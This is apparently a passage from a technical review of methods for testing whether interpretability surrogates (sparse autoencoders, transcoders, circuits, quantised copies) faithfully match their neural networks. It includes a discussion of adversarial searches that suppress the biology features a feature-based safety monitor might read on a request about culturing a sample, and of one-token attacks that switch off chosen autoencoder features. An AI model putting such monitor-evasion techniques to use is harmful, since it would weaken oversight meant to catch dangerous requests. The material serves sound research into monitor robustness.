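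Two studies from November 2026 suggest that disagreements can be common on ordinary inputs too. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Its 8-bit copy answered 5.0 per cent of them differently from the 16-bit original, although accuracy only fell from 49.6 to 49.5 per cent. A copy with about six bits per weight had an accuracy of 49.8 per cent but answered 15.8 per cent of the questions differently from the 8-bit copy. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that converting a model to run on a device can also change a few per cent of individual decisions while accuracy stays about the same. It proposes a set of probe inputs that needs little enough compute to run before every release.

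Interpretable surrogates can disagree with their networks far more than these copies do. The replacement model in the first section did so on about half of prompts. When disagreements are that common, they are easy to find, and a search that stops at the first one, as DFLARE does, will mostly return inputs on which at least one model barely favors its answer. It would be better to keep searching until both models are confident of different answers.

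### Are the altered inputs valid?

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A picture of a car is therefore not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still name an animal. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, because a heavily edited picture of a dog may look unrealistic but still be recognisable as a dog.

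Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked validity automatically with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds pictures well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't. The researchers trained one on the classifier's own data and chose the cut-off for rebuilding quality that best separated real digits from pictures of something else, such as clothes.

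By this standard, 42 per cent of the tests from DeepXplore and two other tools were invalid. On handwritten digits, the rate for DeepXplore depended heavily on the permitted change. More than 90 per cent of the pictures with an altered rectangle were invalid, compared with under 1 per cent of those with small black patches. For lighting changes, the rate was 94 and 63 per cent on two of the networks but under 1 per cent on the other two. Invalid tests also raised neuron coverage. In one example, valid tests activated 69 per cent of a network's neurons, and adding the invalid ones raised this to 81 per cent, so aiming for high coverage may favour invalid tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such measures and still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

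Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, and the search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. But the same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so the gain doesn't show that people would recognise more of the pictures.

Riccio and Tonella had 220 assessors label pictures from five generators, then compared the answers with two automated filters, one of them Dola and colleagues'. The filters agreed with people 78 per cent of the time overall, but some of their errors were large. For example, the assessors accepted 81 per cent of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, while both filters accepted only 35 per cent. The standard digits all have a plain black background, so the filters rejected readable digits on a grey one. Dola and colleagues' 42 per cent is therefore better read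 as the share of tests that look unlike the training data.

On ImageNet photographs, the filters had the opposite problem and accepted everything, including pictures from one generator that assessors could not identify as any real object. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can apparently rebuild almost any texture, even when the textures don't form an object.

### Label preservation

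Label preservation means that a changed input keeps the correct label of the original. A valid image may not meet this condition. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1, the image is valid but its correct label is now 1, so a classifier that answers "1" has made no mistake.

Riccio and Tonella measured the two properties separately. For house numbers, starting from pictures of a 5, the percentages were:

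| Generator | What it alters | Valid by Dola's filter | Valid by people | Valid pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 51 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | A generator's compressed code | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | A generator's early layers | 99 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | The digit's outline | 0 | 61 | 9 |

DeepXplore ran here in a version that tests one network at a time. Sinvad's pictures usually looked like house numbers, but hardly ever like the number Sinvad had started from. The human validity rates are probably too high, because Riccio and Tonella left out pictures on which their two assessors disagreed about validity. They excluded 24 to 32 per cent of the house numbers for this reason, depending on the generator, and these were presumably the least clear ones.

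Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 human participants. They searched inside three types of generator for pictures that a classifier got wrong. The table shows how many of the pictures from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned for each task, survived both checks when the search took large steps:

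| Task | Misclassified pictures | Valid | Valid with original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Disputed pictures count as failures here, so these validity rates are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's. The rates vary widely between tasks. A tester could use 86 per cent of the apparent errors on pizzas but only 4 per cent of those on house numbers. A more powerful generator did not always help, since an older type produced 42 usable handwritten digits out of 96.

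Label preservation matters less when the test compares a surrogate with its network. Suppose a change turns a 5 into a convincing 1, which the network classifies as 1 and the surrogate as 5. A test of the network alone would wrongly report an error, because the image is still labeled 5. But the disagreement between the two models is real, and it occurs on a realistic digit. The label does matter if the auditor wants to say that the surrogate fails "when the picture gets darker", because that description is misleading if the darkening also erased part of the digit.

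### What a list of changes guarantees

Changes like dimming, blurring and covering are called semantic transformations because people can describe each one in words. A disagreement found this way comes with a description that others can test on new inputs. The guarantee that changed inputs stay realistic is strongest when the rule concerns function, as with the Android manifests, where adding any number of entries won't stop the app from working.

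Pictures have no such protection, and a series of mild changes can add up to an extreme one. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that DFLARE's pictures may not match real data, but consider a match highly likely because each change imitates something that happens to real cameras. That reasoning is fair for one change but not for dozens in a row. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, then 25 rounds give a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{25} = 50$, which is heavy static. For two of the 8-bit digit classifiers, DFLARE needed 84 and 117 rounds on average, although it didn't keep every change. A sensible precaution is to cap the total strength of each kind of change at a level measured in real photographs, and to report the mildest version that causes a disagreement.

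The list of changes also has to suit the data. *DiverGet* (2022) uses changes designed for hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than ordinary photographs. It found more disagreements between quantised networks and their originals than DiffChaser did.

The search tests only the changes someone has listed, and DeepXplore's list for pictures has no rain, unusual camera angles or unfamiliar objects. Even a crude change can be worth including. A light blur would preserve an animal's shape but remove many of the camera traces that the imagined pet classifier in the first section relies on. It might change that classifier's answer but not that of a surrogate based on shape. A lighting search would probably miss this disagreement, because brightening leaves most of those traces in place.

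## Bounded perturbations: how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can deviate

A search with a perturbation budget may alter a real input in any way, up to a maximum distance. The inputs within that distance form a region with a simple mathematical shape, so researchers can sometimes prove how large the disagreement inside it can get, as well as search it. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff published such proofs for the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of several language models.

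### Searching inside a budget

The region around an input $x$ is usually a norm ball:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

With $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change to any single number, so the ball is a box in which each number can change independently by up to $\epsilon$. With $p = 2$, it is straight-line distance. For text, researchers often use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens they must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

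The standard way to search such a region is projected gradient descent (which climbs when the aim is to maximise something). It starts at a random point in the region and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_B\Big(x_t + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(f(x_t), g(x_t))\big)\Big).$$

Each number moves by $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the disagreement $D$. If the result lies outside the region, $\Pi_B$ moves it back to the nearest point inside. Because the search can get stuck, people run it from several starting points and keep the largest disagreement they find, which is a lower bound on the worst case.

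A verifier computes an upper bound by passing the whole region through both models at once. This requires approximations, which can make the bound very loose. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives a simple example with $f(x) = 2.1x$ and $g(x) = 2x$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. The two never differ by more than 0.1. But a verifier that treats them separately doesn't use the fact that both receive the same $x$. It computes that $f$ lies between −2.1 and 2.1 and $g$ between −2 and 2, so its upper bound on their difference is 4.1.

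### Proving that two networks agree

ReluDiff avoids this by tracking the difference directly. It compares a network with a compressed copy that has the same structure, pairs each neuron with its counterpart, and bounds the difference between them layer by layer. If the final bound is too loose, it splits the input region and tries again. Paulsen and colleagues proved 745 of 842 properties this way, while no other tool they tried proved more than 413. The other tools could not prove that a network agrees with an identical copy. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) describes a successor with tighter approximations.

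Proofs of this kind mostly cover tiny regions around individual inputs. Over a large region, a compressed network will almost certainly give a different top answer somewhere. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, therefore ask for the same top answer only where the original network's confidence is at least some threshold $c$. At that confidence, the top class's raw score leads every other by at least

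$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which is about 2.2 for $c = 0.9$. If no score differs between the two models by as much as half that lead, their top answers must match.

The VeryDiff tool certified 77 cases on a particle-physics benchmark, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. Some of the guarantees are very weak, though, because for three of the networks the tool could certify agreement only where the original network was at least 99.99999 per cent confident.

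A confidence condition would suit an audit of a surrogate that copies a classifier, because it would exclude disagreements where the classifier is unsure and keep the more alarming ones. It would not restrict the audit to realistic inputs, though, because classifiers can also be very confident about static.

### δ-equivalence

A transcoder has no neuron-by-neuron counterpart in the MLP it replaces, so ReluDiff's pairing does not carry over. Ladner and Althoff instead build a difference network. It feeds the same activations $h$ to the MLP and the transcoder, then subtracts one output from the other. For a sparse autoencoder, which is supposed to return its own input, the MLP branch is simply $h$. A surrogate is δ-equivalent to the network on a region $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if, for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

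$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

depending on its type. The verifier first tries to prove this for $\delta = 100$. It halves δ after each success and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the range between the two. Projected gradient descent, with 200 steps and four starting points, supplies the lower bound.

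The regions come from paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff took 1,000 sentences from a collection of Wikipedia articles and chose a target word in each, the one with the most dictionary senses. They then altered the sentence at three levels:

- They replaced one word before the target with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database.
- They replaced all the content words before the target with synonyms.
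- They had a language model rephrase the sentence, keeping the target word.

For each level, they recorded the network's activations at the target word in every version of the sentence. The region $\mathcal{H}$ is the smallest box that contains these activations.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the median lower and upper bounds on the worst error in a box were 0.055 and 0.225 after one synonym substitution. After a full rephrasing they were 0.187 and 1.935, so the gap between the bounds widened as the region grew. In all the networks tested, the error tended to be larger in deeper layers. The lower bound rose there too, so a loose verifier cannot fully explain the increase.

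These figures measure errors in one layer's activations. As with the sparsified MLPs in the first section, a large error there doesn't necessarily change the network's final output much.

### How many features survive

Ladner and Althoff also measured whether the surrogate's explanation changes. They compared the 20 most active features on the original sentence, $A$, with the 20 most active at the worst point the search found, $B$, using the Jaccard index:

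$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two lists of 20 that share $s$ features have an index of $s/(40 - s)$. The table shows the index at each surrogate's worst layer. These values are upper bounds, because a better search might find less overlap.

| Network | Surrogate | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
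| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, an index of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about two did. Ladner and Althoff's headline drops of 73 and 95 per cent both come from this surrogate, the worst of the nine. For GPT-2's transcoder, about 16 features remained after one synonym substitution and 11 after a rephrasing.

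They illustrate the danger with a request to Gemma 2 2B about how someone could "culture a sample" with equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology, including one for mould growth and one for cellular processes. A monitor that uses those features might block the request. After the attack, none of the four was in the top eight, and only three of the original eight remained there.

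The paper's appendix explains that the attack searched inside the box of activations for a point that would suppress the four biology features. It did not use the features of any reworded sentence, although the paper presents the result as the effect of a trivial synonym, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody". The index values in the table also come from searches inside boxes. Neither result shows that typing "somebody" would change the features a monitor reads.

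### Points that no sentence produces

The difference matters because almost all of a box lies away from the activations that define it. Suppose a box is built from only two versions of a sentence. GPT-2 has 768 activations per token at each layer, and if all of them differ between the two versions, the box has $2^{768}$ corners, or about $10^{231}$. Only two of those corners are activations the network produced. The others mix values from both versions, and perhaps no sentence produces such a mixture.

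A tighter region is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. For two points it is just the line between them. Ladner and Althoff propose starting a proof about a whole network from convex hulls of synonyms, an idea that Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) used in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. If a word's synonyms have embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_T$, their hull contains every weighted average

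$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1.$$

The hull contains the embedding of every synonym and is much smaller than a box. But it also contains points that are not the embedding of any word, such as one that is 40 per cent "big", 35 per cent "large" and 25 per cent "great".

Dong and colleagues trained text classifiers to withstand synonym swaps by searching the convex hull of the synonyms' word vectors for the worst point and training on it. To keep the search near actual words, they added a penalty for spreading the weights over several synonyms. Under one attack that swaps real words, accuracy was 61.6 per cent without the penalty and 75.7 per cent with a moderate one. This suggests that training on worst cases closer to real substitutions made the classifier more robust to them.

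Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between such regions and actual sentences the embedding gap. They found that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They also describe a trade-off in which a smaller ball around a sentence is easier to verify but contains fewer new sentences with the same meaning. Regions built from paraphrases were easier to verify than plain balls and contained more of these sentences, which supports Ladner and Althoff's choice of boxes over a fixed radius.

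A box built from a sample of paraphrases can miss others, so a proof about the box may not cover a user's next rewording. It also covers many activations that no sentence produces.

### One-token attacks on real text

Searching over actual tokens avoids the embedding gap. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They adapted GCG, the token-swapping search that EPO also builds on, to change the features of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B. Each attack could replace one token or add one at the end. Most texts were between five and 30 tokens long.

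To read the features, Li and colleagues appended "The previous sentence is about" to each text and took the activations at the last token. They measured what share of the active features stayed the same. The search had several aims:

- When it tried only to change the features, the share that survived fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.
- When it tried to imitate an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features.
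- When it tried to switch off a single chosen feature, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

It consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active on a text, probably because many of them never activate on anything.

Li and colleagues argue that the network itself hardly changed. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activations, to detect one property of each text, such as whether it was a harmful request. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This is good evidence that the activations still encoded that property. But the activations can change in many other ways while a request remains harmful, and a sparse autoencoder should reflect those changes.

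Li and colleagues also tried ordinary synonyms, without any search. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66 to 73 per cent of the active features stayed active, and none of the individual features they had singled out switched on or off.

For Gemma 2 2B the figure was 73 per cent, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of roughly 0.58. That is lower than the 0.62 Ladner and Althoff reached for the same network by searching for the worst case. The two studies measured features at different positions, used texts of different lengths, and counted different numbers of features. These choices evidently affect the result as much as the strength of the attack does, so neither figure is strong evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

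### Changed features are not disagreement

Neither measure of feature overlap compares the surrogate with the network, which itself changed its prediction on 21 per cent of the one-synonym paraphrases. High overlap can also mislead, since, as Ladner and Althoff point out, a surrogate that activates the same harmless features on every input would have perfect overlap but describe nothing.

That is why they also measure δ. If the features change but δ stays small, either the network's state has changed and the surrogate still matches it, or the state is much the same and the surrogate has rebuilt it from different features. The second case is possible because GPT-2's sparse autoencoder uses 24,576 features to rebuild only 768 numbers. It would be a problem for anyone relying on the feature labels, even though the surrogate and network would still agree.

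One could separate these cases by running real paraphrases through the network and the surrogate and recording, for each paraphrase, how far the network's activations moved, how far the features moved, and how large the reconstruction error was. A paraphrase that hardly moves the activations but changes most of the features would be strong evidence that the explanation is unstable.

### Training for a tighter bound

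Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the region that its errors could reach. This lowered the median verified bound by about 90 per cent. It also reduced the average number of features used on an original sentence from 74.4 to 13.9.

The improved bound is still weak. Its median was about 50, and the lowest for any of the 200 test sentences was 25. No box in the test set extended more than 7.95 from its centre in any direction. Simply returning the centre of the box would therefore have come closer to the true activations, on every test sentence, than the sparse autoencoder provably does. (The bound applies to the worst of 768 numbers, so most of the errors may be much smaller.)

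Retraining also hurt when the region was very small. In a separate test, every box had the same half-width. The median verified bounds were:

| Half-width of the box | Original surrogate | Retrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |

The retrained surrogate is slightly less accurate on the original sentence but makes smaller errors on inputs further from it, so whether it counts as more faithful depends on the perturbation budget.

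Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stay in the top 20 throughout a box. More may stay there in practice, because the proof counts a feature only if fewer than 20 others have a highest value above its lowest value, and those others may never reach their highest values together. The top 20 is also an odd measure for a surrogate that usually has fewer than 20 active features.

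Each of these proofs covers only one layer. To cover a whole network, the outputs that each layer can reach would have to fit inside the box verified for the next layer. Ladner and Althoff did not achieve this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes were about five times too small. Larger boxes would have looser bounds and contain more points that no sentence produces.

### Circuits certified over a region

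Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained firmer guarantees for circuits in small image networks. Their first guarantee covers the input. They fix everything outside the circuit $C$ at constant values $\alpha$ and require that

$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f(z)\|_p \le \delta$$

for every image $z$ in a ball around each reference image. To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image, much as in a difference network, and run a verifier on the pair.

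They find the circuit by starting with the whole network and removing one component at a time, as long as the check still passes. The usual method is the same except that it checks only sample images. The table compares the two over 100 circuits for each task:

| Images | Components, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Components, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
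| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the certified circuits hold over the region, because the method never accepts one that fails. They needed only one to three extra components on average. The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find, but most fail somewhere in the region.

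The second guarantee, for activation patching, requires the circuit to stay within δ when the rest of the network is replaced with any values the network itself produces on images in the region. This restriction on the values excludes many of the abnormal internal states that patching can otherwise create. Circuits found with the common choices, zeros or averages, met this standard between 33 and 63 per cent of the time. Certified circuits were about the same size, and for digits they were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20.

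These guarantees are much more useful than the bounds for GPT-2, but they cover only far smaller networks. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The sampled circuits had a failure rate of 53.5 per cent on photographs, but a circuit fails this test if a single image anywhere in the region breaks it, and that image may have a pattern of faint noise that no camera would produce. The failure rate is therefore not the share of photographs on which the circuits would fail.

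### What a small distance says about realism

Pixel budgets allow that kind of noise by design. If a search may change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, it can add 8 to some values and subtract 8 from others in whatever pattern most increases the disagreement. But it cannot dim a bright photograph by 10 per cent, as a passing cloud might, because a pixel at 200 would have to change by 20.

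Edit distance has the same problem. Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks whether it is safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine. Replacing "wine" with "water" takes one edit but changes the right answer. "Can I drink while I'm on these tablets?" means much the same as the original question but shares hardly any of its words. Both examples are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' assumption that meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of edits. Their one-token budget also has no fluency penalty, so it doesn't limit how odd the new token can be.

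Distances between activations or embeddings are even harder to interpret, because nobody can tell what a point means by looking at it. Casadio and colleagues studied a classifier meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model had rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

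Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many new sentences with the right meaning, and how many with the wrong meaning, fall inside a region. Someone auditing a surrogate could do this with paraphrases not used to build the region, and also record the largest disagreement among those that fall inside. If projected gradient descent finds a much larger disagreement, it may be at a point that no text produces. If the two are close, ordinary rewording can cause a disagreement nearly as large as the one the search found.

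## Three published circuits tested on their own task inputs

Researchers can also test circuits by searching a pool of ordinary inputs for the worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits, using only prompts from the task each circuit is supposed to explain. Two of the three circuits still failed badly on some of these prompts.

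### The tasks

In each task, a language model has to complete a text built from a template:

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to | Tiffany |
| Greater-than | The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16 | Any number from 95 to 99 |
| Docstring | A Python function with the parameters order, match, fields, model, old and parent, then documentation that covers "fields" and "model" and breaks off before the next name | old |

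The network is GPT-2 small for the first two tasks and a four-layer transformer without MLPs for the third.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the indirect-object circuit, which consists of 26 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention layers. According to the paper, the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. This explanation does not depend on which object is given in the sentence or where it is given.

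### Resample ablation

Resample ablation is the form of activation patching in which the values outside the circuit come from a second prompt:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt $x$, such as the one about Tiffany and Sean, and record its prediction $f(x)$.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt $\tilde x$, which has the same form but lacks the information needed for the answer. Record what each component passes to each later one. The corrupted prompt has three unrelated names for indirect objects and a year ending in 01 for greater-than. For docstring, the documentation need not match the function's parameters.
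3. Run the network on $x$ again. Leave the connections inside the circuit alone, but on every connection outside it, substitute the value recorded from $\tilde x$.
4. Record the new prediction, $g(x, \tilde x)$, and compute $\text{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,g(x,\tilde x))$.

The surrogate's answer therefore depends on two prompts, only one of which affects the network's answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the procedure deletes only information that differs between the prompts. If both describe someone giving something away, the rest of the network can still supply the information that a name should come next. The more the prompts differ, the more the circuit has to compute by itself.

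### What the search found

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and tested all million pairs. The original datasets had paired prompts more strictly. For indirect objects, for example, both prompts in a pair had the same place and object. An appendix repeats the test with a million pairs matched in this way. The divergences, in nats, were:

| Task | Free pairing, mean | Free pairing, maximum | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, maximum |
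|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, six of the ten worst indirect-object cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that parts of the network outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active when romantic objects appear. But the other four cases, including the worst one, were about a basketball, and the four kiss cases all used the same clean sentence. Grouping all million pairs by object gives stronger support. The circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, though it also did so on some other objects.

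The greater-than circuit had the same top answer as the network in all ten of its worst cases. This is limited evidence, because those ten cases contain only two different clean prompts. The paper attributes the divergence to the number of valid answers. After 1694 only five endings are valid, whereas a corrupted year ending in 01 allows 98. But even if the circuit followed the corrupted prompt completely, predictions spread evenly over the valid endings would give a divergence of only $\ln(98/5) \approx 3.0$ nats, well below 5.31.

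### How much comes from the test

Seven of the ten worst docstring cases use the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit output "file", a word that does not occur in the clean prompt. Something similar probably happened in the indirect-object task, where the circuit output "them" in eight of the ten worst cases. A corrupted prompt like "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to" would naturally end with that word. These cases show that connections outside the circuit can change the output, but not that the network would ever behave this way in normal use.

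uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give three reasons for pairing prompts freely:

- Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them should make no difference.
- The extra information that free pairing removes is not needed for the task.
- Every prompt still follows the task's narrow template.

This is a reasonable way to test the explanation, but it is harsher than the test the circuit originally passed. In that test, Wang and colleagues replaced activity outside the circuit with averages over prompts from the same template, to preserve grammatical information.

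The figures for free pairing also seem to contain an error. In one of the ten worst indirect-object cases, the network and the circuit both rank "Erica" first, but the reported divergence is 13.35 nats. The network scores "Erica" far above any other token. If it gives "Erica" a probability near 1, a divergence of 13.35 means that the circuit gives it a probability of about one in 600,000. But GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked one must have a probability of at least one in 50,257. The listed matched pairs show no such conflict, so they are the safer evidence.

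Matching lowers the mean divergence by 65 to 96 per cent, and "file" no longer dominates the worst docstring cases. Restricting the search to realistic inputs made failures smaller and rarer, but serious ones remain. In all ten of the worst indirect-object cases listed, the circuit named the giver instead of the recipient. For example, when Steven gave a kiss after an outing with Alicia, the network answered "Alicia" but the circuit answered "Steven". Eight of these ten cases involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are only three of the dataset's eight objects.

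The greater-than circuit did much better, although its top answer differed from the network's in six of the ten cases where the two matched worst. After "1520 to 15", the network's top answers were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All of these are valid, but the circuit seems to have lost the network's tendency to produce round numbers.

### Answers the network gets wrong

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the same three circuits on 100 prompts per task, with three corrupted prompts for each. The indirect-object circuit gave the network's answer 99 per cent of the time, and the greater-than circuit gave a valid number 99.7 per cent of the time. The docstring circuit gave the network's answer only 34 per cent of the time, so its failures can be found without a search. Geng and colleagues also warn that activations from real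 prompts can disrupt a circuit, so the test may cause part of any gap between a circuit and the network.

A circuit can agree with its network on about 99 per cent of inputs and still disagree on most of the rare inputs that the network gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 on which it ranked the wrong name above the correct one. They then tested the circuit by replacing activity outside it with averages. The circuit matched the network on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the network got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those that the network got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit ranked the correct name higher, so someone who studied only the circuit would overestimate the network's reliability.

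To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues added heads at particular positions in the sentence until the circuit reproduced 75 per cent of the errors in a new test set, up from 14 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. For each of the 137 newly reproduced errors, they then replaced what the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from the word "snack". With this change, the larger circuit gave the correct name in 107 cases.

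The object evidently influences which name GPT-2 chooses, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected. Free pairing can therefore remove information that the network uses. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters, so the romantic explanation remains a guess.

### Scoring one prompt at a time

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a very bad score on a single prompt. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the network's preference for the correct name the indirect-object circuit reproduced, as a percentage. The average looked good, but a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. They recommended reporting worst cases as well as averages.

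Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider such extremes "largely benign". Their measure of unfaithfulness on one prompt is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_g}{Q_f}\right|,$$

where $Q_f$ is how much the network's preference for the right answer changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and $Q_g$ is the same change for the circuit. If $Q_f$ is 0.002 and $Q_g$ is 0.042, then $U$ is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that very high scores usually came from prompts where $Q_f$ was close to zero.

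This is a good reason to distrust extreme ratios, but it doesn't explain the failures on matched pairs. KL divergence has no such denominator, and a circuit that outputs "Steven" instead of "Alicia" has given a different answer.

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) deals with unstable ratios by capping the score. The score is 1 when the circuit and network agree exactly, and 0 when they differ by at least as much as the network's own output changes between the two prompts. The cap prevents a few odd prompts from dominating an average, but it is less suited to a search for the worst case because every failure beyond the cap gets the same score.

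### What the pool leaves out

A random pool can show how common a failure is, which optimised inputs cannot. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples this takes. With 1,282 independent samples, for example, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of all cases have a divergence at or below the sample's 96th percentile. Their million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they suggest counting the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples.

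No such calculation bounds the maximum, because a random sample can miss rare failures. A pool of 1,000 random prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing a failure that affects one prompt in 1,000, and a 90 per cent chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. Certified circuits like those of Hadad and colleagues do bound the maximum over a whole region, but only for much smaller networks.

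The calculation also doesn't cover prompts that the template cannot produce. The dataset has eight objects, so the search could find a problem on prompts about kisses but not one on prompts about, for example, letters or medicines. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect worse results on untested inputs, and ask what would happen if Mary planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

Later work suggests that a circuit can fail after even modest changes to the template. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or turning active sentences into passive ones. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants did both circuits work on each other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did,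 and in seven neither did. One circuit, found on prompts that asked about the first item in a list, reproduced 93 per cent of the network's performance on those prompts but 27 per cent on prompts about the eighth.

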